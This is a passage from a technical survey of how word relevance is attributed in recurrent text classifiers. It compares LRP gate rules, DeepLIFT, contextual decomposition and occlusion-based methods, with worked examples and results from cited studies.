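| Proportional | $\frac{a_g}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | $\frac{a_s}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | 9, −8 |
| Absolute value | $\frac{\lvert a_g\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert a_s\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert} R_p$ | 0.53, 0.47 |
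| Half and half | $0.5\, R_p$ | $0.5\, R_p$ | 0.5, 0.5 |

In every row the two shares add up to 1. All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation cannot settle which of them is right.

The network multiplies the gate and the signal, but the proportional rule divides relevance as if they were added. When the two have opposite signs and similar sizes, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilizer from 0.001 to 0.2, the smallest value they tried that kept this rule numerically stable. In the example above, that changes the shares from 9 and −8 to about 3 and −2.7, and the stabilizer absorbs two thirds of the relevance.

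Using absolute values prevents the cancellation, but it still compares two quantities with different functions. A wide-open gate with a value of 0.9 therefore receives most of the relevance when the signal is a weak 0.2, simply because the gate's value is larger.

There is a decent argument for splitting relevance equally between the two factors. If both start at zero and are restored one at a time, the product stays at zero until the second factor is back, so the second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor half. The weak point is the starting value, because zero is a natural value for "no signal", but a gate whose weighted input is zero has the value 0.5.

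Giving any relevance to gates also causes numerical trouble when that relevance is passed back to the gates' inputs. A tanh unit whose weighted sum is near zero has an output near zero too, so it usually carries little relevance, but a sigmoid unit with the same sum outputs about 0.5 and can carry a lot. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the epsilon rule fails to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that this mismatch was the cause. Suppose a half-open gate has a relevance of 0.5 and a weighted sum of 0.01, made up of contributions of 1 and −0.99. With the usual stabilizer, its two inputs receive about 45 and −45. Signal-take-all avoids this problem because it never sends relevance into a gate.

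### The case for giving the signal everything

The original argument for signal-take-all is that the gate's value already affects the relevance scores through the forward pass, even though the gate receives no score of its own. A nearly closed input gate makes the product of gate and signal small, so the product receives little of the cell's relevance and passes little on to the signal.

In 2019 Arras and colleagues added a mathematical argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that Grégoire Montavon and colleagues had developed to justify LRP rules. It treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the unit's inputs and approximates that function by a straight line from a root, a point where the relevance is zero. Each input then receives its own term of the approximation. Let $u$ be the weighted sum that goes into the gate, $v$ the weighted sum that goes into the signal, and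 $k$ a constant that makes the model match the observed relevance. The relevance of the product is then

$$\hat{R}_p(u, v) = \sigma(u) \cdot \tanh(v) \cdot k$$

A sigmoid is never zero, so the relevance can vanish only where $\tanh(v) = 0$, that is, at $v = 0$. The root nearest to the observed point $(u, v)$ is therefore $(u, 0)$, with the gate unchanged and the signal gone. The two first-order terms at this root are

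$$R_g = \sigma'(u) \cdot \tanh(0) \cdot k \cdot (u - u) = 0 \qquad\qquad R_s = \sigma(u) \cdot \tanh'(0) \cdot k \cdot (v - 0) = \sigma(u) \cdot v \cdot k$$

The gate's term is zero. If the signal is linear, or is a ReLU (which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise), the signal's term equals the whole relevance, which is exactly the signal-take-all rule (LRP-all). With a tanh, the signal's term differs from the relevance because it contains $v$ where the relevance contains $\tanh(v)$. The term is about 1% too large at $v = 0.2$ and about twice the relevance at $v = 2$. LRP-all still passes on the actual relevance.

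The argument for signal-take-all is sound, but it rests only on the fact that tanh passes through zero and the sigmoid doesn't, so it would apply equally to a network with random weights. Expanding a single product can't show whether a particular trained LSTM uses its gates to carry information. Tests on standard LSTMs, where signal-take-all did best of the four rules, are better support for it.

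### The whole backward pass

Poerner and colleagues write out the complete pass for an LSTM with signal-take-all. Without the stabilizers, and with all divisions entry by entry, it begins with three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(h_T) &= w_c \odot h_T\\
R(c_t) &= R(h_t) + \frac{f_{t+1} \odot c_t}{c_{t+1}} \odot R(c_{t+1})\\
R(g_t) &= \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t} \odot R(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

At the last word, $R(c_T)$ is simply $R(h_T)$. Let $q_t = W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g$ be the weighted sum inside the candidate signal. The epsilon rule divides the signal's relevance between the current word and the previous hidden state:

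$$R(x_{t,d}) = \sum_j \frac{U_{g,jd}\, x_{t,d}}{q_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j}) \qquad\qquad R(h_{t-1,d}) = \sum_j \frac{W_{g,jd}\, h_{t-1,d}}{q_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j})$$

The gates $i_t$ and $f_t$ appear only as multipliers, and the weight matrices that compute the gates do not appear. The output gate does not appear either, because all the relevance of $h_t$ passes to $c_t$. In a bidirectional network, the program runs the pass through both LSTMs and adds the two scores for each word.

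An invented example with a single hidden unit illustrates the calculation. The text is "not good", the target class is "positive", the class weight is 2 and the output bias is 0.1. After "not", the cell state is −0.3. At "good", the forget gate is 0.8, the input gate 0.9, the candidate signal 0.8 and the output gate 0.7. The cell state becomes $0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, the hidden state is $0.7 \times \tanh(0.48) = 0.31$, and the class score is 0.72. Before the tanh, the candidate signal at "good" is the sum of 1.3 from the word, −0.3 from the previous hidden state and 0.1 from the bias. At "not", it is the sum of −0.75 from the word and 0.05 from the bias.

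| Where the relevance is | Amount | How the rule divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Output unit | 0.72 | hidden state 0.62, bias 0.10 |
| Final cell state | 0.62 | signal of "good" 0.94, old memory −0.31 |
| Signal of "good" | 0.94 | "good" 1.11, previous hidden state −0.26, bias 0.09 |
| Cell state after "not" | −0.57 | signal of "not" −0.57 |
| Signal of "not" | −0.57 | "not" −0.61, bias 0.04 |

The cell state after "not" receives relevance of −0.31 from the memory and −0.26 from the hidden state. The final scores are 1.11 for "good" and −0.61 for "not". They add up to 0.50, below the class score of 0.72, because three biases absorbed the remaining 0.22. Real networks have many more units and steps, but a user can still compare the sum of the word scores with the class score to see how much the biases absorbed.

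In a GRU, the update gate appears in two products and receives no relevance from either. The reset gate, which appears in the product inside the candidate state, also receives none.

### How relevance fades along the memory

The second equation of the pass is the one that carries relevance back through time. Write the relevance of the final cell state as $R(c_T) = c_T \odot \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is whatever factor makes this true. The final cell is the sum $f_T \odot c_{T-1} + i_T \odot g_T$, so the epsilon rule divides its relevance into

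$$R(g_T) = i_T \odot g_T \odot \kappa \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(c_{T-1}) = f_T \odot c_{T-1} \odot \kappa$$

The older cell state now has the factor $f_T \odot \kappa$ in place of $\kappa$. It is itself a sum of the same form, and each further step back adds one more forget gate:

$$R(g_t) = \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t \odot \kappa$$

The relevance of a word's signal is what the word added to the cell state, multiplied by all the later forget gates and by a factor that is the same for every word. Apart from that factor, it is the word's term in the sum that makes up the final cell state. Unless the forget gates stay at 1, relevance shrinks exponentially with distance, and Arras and colleagues conclude that only the few most recent steps will receive any.

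That is true for gates well below 1, but not for gates close to 1. As with gradients, a score that shrinks along this route reflects a memory that has faded.

The derivation assumes that the candidate signal depends only on the current word, so no relevance passes back through it to earlier hidden states. In a standard LSTM, the candidate signal also depends on the previous hidden state, so some relevance does pass back. In the two-word example, this path supplied −0.26 of the −0.57 that reached "not", nearly half. An early word can therefore receive a sizeable score even when the forget gates are almost closed, if the LSTM passes information along mainly through its hidden state.

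### Words that act only through a gate

Signal-take-all treats each gate as a fixed weight at each time step, even though the words set the gates. Suppose "not" only lowered the input gate for "good" from 0.9 to 0.1. The class score for "positive" would drop and "good" would get a small positive score, but "not" would get exactly zero despite having caused the drop. The word scores would still add up as they should, so checking the total would not expose the problem.

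Arras and colleagues compared LRP rules for gates using a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but a coin counts only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. They trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the record of a game, then used LRP to find the events responsible for it. With signal-take-all, the coins got relevance and the moneybag got none. With the proportional rule or half and half, the moneybag and the moves that led to it also got relevance. The network had stored whether the agent had the moneybag, and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter.

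The experiment proves that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't measure how often it matters in text. Arras and colleagues redesigned the LSTM so that its candidate signal received only the current input. An earlier event could then influence a later signal only through the input gate, which makes the blind spot as large as possible. In a standard LSTM, the hidden state also feeds the candidate signal, so some relevance can get back to the earlier event. They also show results only for individual games.

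That second route explains why "not" can have a score. The word enters the candidate signal at its own step and adds to memory. Its hidden state then enters the candidate signal of the next word. In a bidirectional network, the backward LSTM processes "good" before "not", so it computes the signal for "not" with "good" already in its hidden state.

The score of "not" can change sign with the words that follow, as it did in the 2017 heat maps of the sentiment LSTM. Under signal-take-all, a word's score is a sum over many paths from its embedding to the output. The embedding and the weights fix the sign of each path. Gates and tanh units only scale it, because a gate is positive and a tanh output has the same sign as its input. The other words set these scaling factors. The total can therefore change sign if "good" strengthens the paths on which "not" counts as negative and "horrible" strengthens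 those on which it counts as positive.

The gates affect the scores, but signal-take-all gives words no credit for setting them. If "good" opened the gates that gave "not" its negative score, the score of "not" includes the effect of "good" on those gates.

### Other procedures that go by the name LRP

Ancona and colleagues sent relevance through the product as one would send a gradient, which seems a natural alternative to the four rules. They showed that in a network without products, epsilon-rule LRP is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation if the slope of each activation function is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, and the final result is multiplied by the network's input. Standard software can do this with a few lines of code, so they also ran it on an LSTM and used the usual gradient for the products.

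This breaks conservation. In their scheme a unit's relevance is its value times a multiplier $m$. For a product $p = g \cdot s$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to $g$ is $s$, and with respect to $s$ it is $g$. The multipliers become $m_g = m_p\, s$ and $m_s = m_p\, g$, and so

$$R_g = m_p\, s \cdot g = R_p \qquad\qquad R_s = m_p\, g \cdot s = R_p$$

Each factor receives the full relevance, so the total doubles at every product. An LSTM has three products per step, so relevance can grow many times larger by the time it reaches an early word.

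Ancona and colleagues noticed the same failure in DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that scores inputs relative to a baseline. They illustrate it with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which equals 4 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$ and 0 at the all-zero baseline. DeepLIFT in this form gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients give 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to the correct total of 4.

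They advised against this form of DeepLIFT for networks with products, and acknowledged that LRP could work on LSTMs with an adjusted product rule. Arras and colleagues later called the LRP results for recurrent networks inconclusive for the same reason. Poor LRP scores from that study are evidence about gradient backpropagation through gates, but provide little evidence about signal-take-all.

More recent work also shows how loosely people use the name. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how much longer equipment will last, describes its explanations as LRP but considers the detailed backward pass through an LSTM out of scope. It divides the LSTM's relevance among the input features by the absolute size of their weights:

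$$R_i = \sum_h \frac{|w_{i,h}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i',h}|}\, R_h$$

The formula does not include input values, gates or memory, so a feature gets the same fraction whether its value is zero or at its maximum. Comparing LRP results on LSTMs requires knowing which rule produced them.

By contrast, *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) still uses signal-take-all for every product. Its networks track interactions between people or countries over time and use a GRU to keep a memory for each one. For the linear layers, the paper uses the gamma rule instead of the epsilon rule, replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.1$, positive weights count 10% more, which makes near-cancellation less likely.

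One experiment simulated an epidemic among 500 people and trained a network to predict who was infected. In the illustrated case, LRP ranked every link of the most probable infection chain among the 20 most relevant events, while occlusion and gradient×input found at most the last few links. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows that LRP's signal-take-all rule can carry relevance far back through a gated memory.

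### LSTMs redesigned for LRP

Another response is to remove the LSTM features that cause trouble for LRP, as *RUDDER* and the 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues do. Their LSTMs fix the forget gate at 1, so relevance doesn't fade with distance. They compute the candidate signal with a sigmoid, so everything a word writes into memory is positive and contributions can't cancel. The current word reaches the cell only through the candidate signal, and the gates depend only on the outputs of other memory cells. Negative biases keep the memory from drifting upwards at every step.

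With these changes, the deep Taylor expansion no longer favours the signal, because the product of two sigmoids is never zero and the expansion has no root to start from. Since both factors are positive, the proportional rule can't produce unbounded relevance, and it coincides with the absolute-value rule. In the moneybag game, where the network had this design, the rules that assign relevance to gates gave more useful explanations. Some relevance still got stuck in the cell, mostly through the input gate at the first step.

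The most radical version has no gates at all:

$$g_t = \alpha\, \sigma(U_g x_t + b_g) \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t \qquad h_t = \beta \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The final cell is a plain sum over words, so LRP can divide it among them without any awkward choices. But the sum doesn't depend on word order, so a classifier that uses only the network's final state gives the same output for "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap".

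The milder versions keep some sensitivity to order. Arras and colleagues expect that these versions can often match a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but leave testing this to future work. None of them helps explain an existing standard LSTM.

### DeepLIFT

The comparative studies often run LRP beside three related methods that also split up the output. DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the closest to it. It runs the network twice, on the text and on a baseline such as all-zero embeddings, and divides the difference between the two class scores. At a linear layer each input receives

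$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(a_i - \bar{a}_i)\, w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\, R_j$$

where the bars mark values from the baseline run. The bias is the same in both runs and drops out of the difference, so it absorbs nothing.

DeepLIFT was not designed for products. Poerner and colleagues adapted it to LSTMs by treating gates as weights, as in signal-take-all. The gates take different values for the text and the baseline, and this version uses the values from the text. Suppose the input gate is 0.9 for the text and 0.5 for the baseline, while the signal is 0.5 and 0.1. The amount written into the cell then differs by $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$ between the two runs. The formula credits the signal with $0.9 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.36$. The remaining 0.04 comes from the change in the gate and is not assigned to any input. DeepLIFT with this treatment therefore misses the gate's effect, as LRP-all does,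 although here the omission shows up as a gap in the total.

### Cell decomposition and contextual decomposition

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, took a more direct route and scored each word by how much it changes the memory. Their first version compared the squashed cell state before and after each word. It often gave high scores to words that the network went on to forget, so they multiplied in the later forget gates. With $F_t = \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j$, the score in cell decomposition is

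$$R_t = w_c \cdot \Big(o_T \odot \big[\tanh(F_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(F_{t-1} \odot c_{t-1})\big]\Big)$$

Each term cancels part of the next when the scores are added, so the total is exactly the class score minus the output bias.

Cell decomposition and LRP both reduce a word's score by the later forget gates, but they treat saturation differently. Suppose two words each add 1.5 to a cell entry and nothing is forgotten. The entry ends at 3 and its tanh is 0.995. Cell decomposition gives the first word 0.905 and the second 0.090, because the entry was already nearly saturated when the second word arrived. LRP divides the 0.995 in proportion to the contributions, so each word gets half. An equal division seems fairer because both words added the same amount to the memory, but cell decomposition better measures what each word changed when the network read it.

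Murdoch and Szlam tested the scores by extracting high-scoring phrases and building a simple classifier that only searches for those phrases. On a set of questions about films, the LSTM ranked the right answer first 80.1% of the time. The phrase classifier reached 74.3% with cell decomposition, 69.4% with the version that ignores forgetting, and 57.4% with gradients. The phrases contain much of what the LSTM uses, but the test measures faithfulness only indirectly, because a phrase can predict the answer without being what the LSTM relied on.

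Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed next, deals with interactions between words. The user picks a word or phrase, and the program runs the LSTM forward while splitting every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad\qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves other words. To split a tanh or a sigmoid, the method averages over the orders in which one could add its inputs. For two inputs, the first one's part is

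$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The input gates, forget gates and signals all become sums in this way. Expanding their products gives terms that involve only the phrase, terms that involve only the rest, and cross-terms. Cross-terms between the phrase and other words go to $\gamma$. The score of the phrase is $w_c \cdot \beta_T$.

If "not" acts by closing the gate for "good", that effect is a cross-term, which Murdoch and colleagues' method includes in the score of the phrase "not good" but not in either word's own score. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase's score therefore measures the interaction, which a single list of LRP scores can't do. Because the scores of separate words leave out interactions, they don't have to add up to the class score. The method also needs a fresh pass through the text for every word, whereas LRP scores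 all the words with one forward and one backward pass. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve their results.

Murdoch and colleagues' main example is the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a negative review. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while gradient×input, integrated gradients, cell decomposition and occlusion all failed to score "favorite" as positive. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure of the other methods, but those methods may equally be measuring something different. "Favorite" is positive on its own, but in this phrase it helps convey that the writer no longer likes the place, so a method that scores words in context could reasonably mark it as negative.

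They also compared word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier that ignores word order. On the sentiment treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and colleagues object that an LSTM can use order and context, so word scores that describe it faithfully should sometimes differ from those weights. The objection is strong, because a method that perfectly described how the LSTM handles negation would score lower for doing so.

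## Occlusion and word removal

Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it needs no rule for dividing credit between a gate and a signal. However, every score depends on how the network responds to an artificially altered text.

The program first runs the network on the original text $x$ and stores the class score. It then replaces one word's embedding, usually with zeros, and runs the network on the altered text $x_{\setminus t}$. The relevance score is the drop in the class score:

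$$R_t = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus t})$$

The program puts the word back and moves on to the next one. A word gets a positive score if the class score falls without it, and a negative score if the class score rises.

A text of $T$ words takes $T+1$ runs of $T$ steps each, so the computation grows with the square of the length. A 20-word sentence needs 420 LSTM steps, and a film review of 774 tokens needs about 600,000. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many altered copies in one batch. In an LSTM that reads in one direction, the states before the altered word stay the same, and reusing them saves about half the computation.

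### A blanked word inside an LSTM

Setting $x_t$ to zero removes the word's own terms from the gates and the signal, but the step still runs:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

At a blank, the previous hidden state and the biases still drive the gates, so the LSTM erases part of its memory and writes something new. It then processes the next word with a different hidden state, which changes that word's gates and signal, and this effect continues to the end of the text. In a bidirectional network, the backward LSTM also carries the effect to the words before the blank.

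In the invented "not good" example from the LRP calculation, the class score for "positive" was 0.72. Blanking "good" lowers the weighted sum inside the candidate signal from 1.1 to −0.2, which is the contribution of the previous hidden state and the bias. If the forget, input and output gates take the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 without the word, the cell state becomes $0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 \times (-0.20) = -0.31$ and the class score becomes −0.26. The occlusion score of "good" is therefore $0.72 - (-0.26) = 0.98$.

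Blanking "not" leaves only 0.025 in memory when the network reaches "good". The hidden state no longer lowers the signal of "good", which rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If the input gate also opens from 0.90 to 0.94, the cell state is $0.8 \times 0.025 + 0.94 \times 0.89 = 0.86$, the class score is 1.07, and "not" scores −0.35. About 0.03 of that comes through the gate, and signal-take-all assigns "not" no relevance for this effect. The two occlusion scores add up to 0.63. They need not equal the class score, because occlusion has no conservation property.

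Omission deletes the word and closes the gap, so every later word moves up one place. The move itself changes nothing, because an LSTM doesn't number its positions, but the word's step disappears, along with its forget gate. Zeroing the word keeps the step. If the real word had a forget gate of 0.95 and the blank has one of 0.7, zeroing weakens everything the LSTM had stored from earlier words, and the word's score partly reflects that loss. Omission avoids this, but it joins words that weren't next to each other. Deleting "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not a film", where "not" negates "film" instead of "good".

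A third option is to replace the word with the token that many systems use for words outside their vocabulary. This token may have appeared in training, which would make it a less unusual input than a row of zeros. However, the network may also have learned something from the token, for instance that unknown words in film reviews tend to be actors' names.

### Scores, probabilities and windows

Occlusion can also record the drop in the class probability. These drops sum to zero across the classes, so a word that supports one class must count against at least one other. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) propose this zero sum as a requirement for any explanation method, since a word with positive relevance for every class explains little. Differences in class scores don't meet this requirement. Arras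 and colleagues think the probability version did better in their deletion test because it takes all classes into account.

Changes in probability can be misleadingly small when the network is very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.009, although the odds drop by a factor of ten. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is a change of 0.1, but it reduces the odds by only a third. Some researchers therefore use the change in log-odds. This does not affect how the words rank within a single text, because both measures start from the same original probability and grow as the altered text's probability falls. The choice of measure matters when one compares or averages scores across texts.

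The program can also remove several neighbouring words at once. Poerner and colleagues score a word by the average effect of removing each run of $N$ words that contains it:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big[ s_c(x) - s_c\big(x_{\setminus \{t-N+j,\,\dots,\,t+j-1\}}\big) \Big]$$

With $N = 1$ this is ordinary occlusion or omission. Wider windows need about as many runs, since each run counts towards every word in its window, but they also spread a word's score to its neighbours. If "terrible" is the only word that matters and $N = 3$, the words next to it get two thirds of its score and those two words away get one third.

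### Early findings on recurrent networks

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces occlusion to 2008 work by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko and 2014 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who covered parts of images. Two papers from 2016 applied it to recurrent text models.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set words, single embedding dimensions and hidden units to zero. They measured the relative change in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If $\ell$ is the loss on the full text and $\ell_{\setminus t}$ the loss without the word, the importance is the average of

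$$\frac{\ell_{\setminus t} - \ell}{\ell}$$

over the texts that contain the word. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. Other sentiment words mostly followed the same order. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help a network focus on such words.

The measure exaggerates that contrast because it divides by the original loss, which is tiny when the network is confident. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 gives an importance of about 104, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.35 gives about 0.5. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three networks and may simply have been more confident.

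The measure can't go below −1, since the loss can't fall below zero. Scores near −1 mark words that misled the network. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it removed nine tenths of the loss. "Skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". This makes occlusion useful for debugging a classifier, when someone wants to know which word caused an error.

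Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, introduced the omission score. They deleted a word and compared the network's final hidden states for the two texts:

$$\text{omission}(t) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(x),\, h_{\text{end}}(x_{\setminus t})\big)$$

Their system had two GRUs that shared word embeddings and read the same image captions. One predicted image features, and the other predicted the next word. Omission scores in the image GRU were high mostly for nouns, lower for adjectives and lower still for verbs. In the next-word GRU the scores were more even, and function words such as prepositions and determiners mattered relatively more. Since the GRUs shared captions and embeddings, the difference must come from what each had learned to predict.

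The omission score has no sign and no target class. It shows that a word moved the final state, but the move might be in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Kádár and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the image that best matched each altered caption. For a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, the system retrieved a matching picture, but without "baby" it retrieved one of a man lying on a bed.

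### Words that back each other up, words that work together

Every version of occlusion assumes that the output on the altered text shows what the word did in the original. This assumption can fail even if the network handles the altered text well.

Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and each adds 3 to the same cell entry. The entry's tanh is almost exactly 1 with both words, 0.995 with one and 0 with neither. Blanking just one word changes the tanh by only 0.005, so both words look irrelevant. The low scores are correct in the sense that the network could do without either word, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither word mattered. This mistake is a particular risk with long reviews, which often contain several words that express the same opinion.

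Conversely, occlusion gives too much credit when words depend on each other. In the game where coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag, suppose a record has five coins and the network predicts the reward correctly. Blanking the moneybag lowers the prediction by five points and blanking any one coin lowers it by one, so the scores add up to ten for a reward of five. Occlusion does find the moneybag, which signal-take-all missed, but it counts the joint effect twice, once for the moneybag and once across the coins.

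Wider windows help with repeated evidence only if the repetition is close by. "Superb" in the first sentence and "brilliant" in the last do not fit in one window of three or even seven words. Li and colleagues went further and searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. Trying every combination would take too long, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose which words to drop. The reward was one divided by the number of removed words if the class changed, and zero otherwise.

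Li and colleagues tried this on hotel reviews that rate aspects such as location and service. For a bidirectional LSTM, the search often had to remove many words to change the predicted class, sometimes including passages about a different aspect. It needed to remove fewer for a memory network, which uses attention, and they conclude that the memory network is the better model. But the LSTM classified some aspects poorly, with 29.8% accuracy on rooms over five rating levels. With a model this weak, the predicted class may change more because the text is damaged than because evidence is lost.

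They also found redundancy among embedding dimensions. In a network that labels words with grammatical and other features, one dimension of the GloVe embeddings dominated nearly every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dimension took its place, and removing both didn't hurt performance. A high occlusion score therefore shows what one trained network relies on, which the task may not require.

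### Texts unlike anything in training

Occluding a word can produce an unnatural text, and the change in the network's output may reflect that unnaturalness rather than the word's importance. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, though the comma is unlikely to have contributed that much to the positive sentiment. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed on a subtraction task for a similar reason, because the network had not been trained on inputs with one of the two numbers missing.

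A related problem is that deletion can make text ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment model that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It 's a masterpiece." leaves "It 's a .", which the model would label negative. Nearly every word in a positive review would then seem to matter, while no word in a negative review would, because the ungrammatical text gets the same label as the original.

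In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that when removing a word changes a single trained model's output, the missing word caused the change. Their objection is that people expect a relevance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings. Two networks that agree on every real review could therefore give the same word different occlusion scores for reasons unrelated to the reviews.

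### Replacing a word with likely words

One remedy is to fill the gap with words that fit. A language model, which predicts words from their context, proposes replacements, and the program averages the classifier's output over them:

$$R_t = P_c(x) - \sum_{w} p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid x_{\setminus t})\; P_c(x \text{ with } w \text{ at position } t)$$

Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements per word from the language model BERT. Kim and colleagues also use BERT, but they try every token in its vocabulary of 30,522 that has a probability of at least 0.00001, and they compare log-odds instead of probabilities. This takes an average of 791 runs per word, while ordinary occlusion takes one. Raising the probability cut-off to 0.0001 reduces the average to 171 and hardly changes the scores.

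The results differ from those of plain occlusion. Harbecke and Alt explained the predictions of RoBERTa, a transformer, on three tasks. The correlation between their scores and those from deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical. These correlations do not show which scores are more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanation methods.

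Kim and colleagues tested occlusion with replacements sampled from BERT on sentiment classifiers, including a bidirectional LSTM with attention. They replaced up to 20% of the tokens in 700 sentences, highest scores first, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where lower is better. Their method reached 0.497, against 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zeros. The lead is small, and the test also replaces tokens with samples from BERT, which favours their method. In a separate comparison, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with sampled replacements and 0.175 with zeros. This fits the complaint about commas, but it measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement.

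Sampled words also add evidence of their own. RoBERTa classifies "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and deleting "forced" makes little difference because "condescending" is still there. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm" and "beautiful", either of which flipped the prediction to positive. "Forced" therefore got a high score, but partly because "beautiful" is praise. Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative class in a sentence with "disappointing", since a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Both results reasonably measure how a word compares with its usual alternatives, but they don't show what the network would do without the word.

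Repeated evidence may get even harder to see, because in "a dull, boring film" a good language model would often replace "boring" with another negative word, and the output would barely change. The scores also depend on the language model used. In one review, "movie" scored 0.631 with standard BERT and 0.321 after Kim and colleagues had trained BERT further on film reviews.

### Training the network on gaps

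Hase and colleagues prefer to change the classifier. During training, they add a second copy of each text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged, so that texts with missing words resemble the training data. When they tested this on BERT, accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words also mattered much less.

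For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Accuracy stayed highest when they used BERT's mask token or stopped the model from attending to the removed words. Zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token, and replacements from a language model were often more than 10 points below the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar a text is to the model, which seems an unfair test of sampled replacements. If BERT fills half of a negative review with praise, the classifier should change its prediction, however natural the text.

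BERT learns a mask token in pretraining, but an LSTM trained from scratch has no such token, and no attention that can be switched off for individual words. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention in this way to hide words from a transformer without changing the positions of the others. The closest equivalent in an LSTM would be to copy its state across the hidden word, which is the same as deleting the word. An LSTM could also be trained on text with blanked words, since this needs no special architecture, but Hase and colleagues tested only transformers. This training also produces a new network, so it doesn't help explain the original one.

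Madsen and colleagues mask words when training their language models and vary the masking rate from none of the text to all of it, so their Steerling-8B was trained on texts with any number of gaps.

### Work on replacements in 2026

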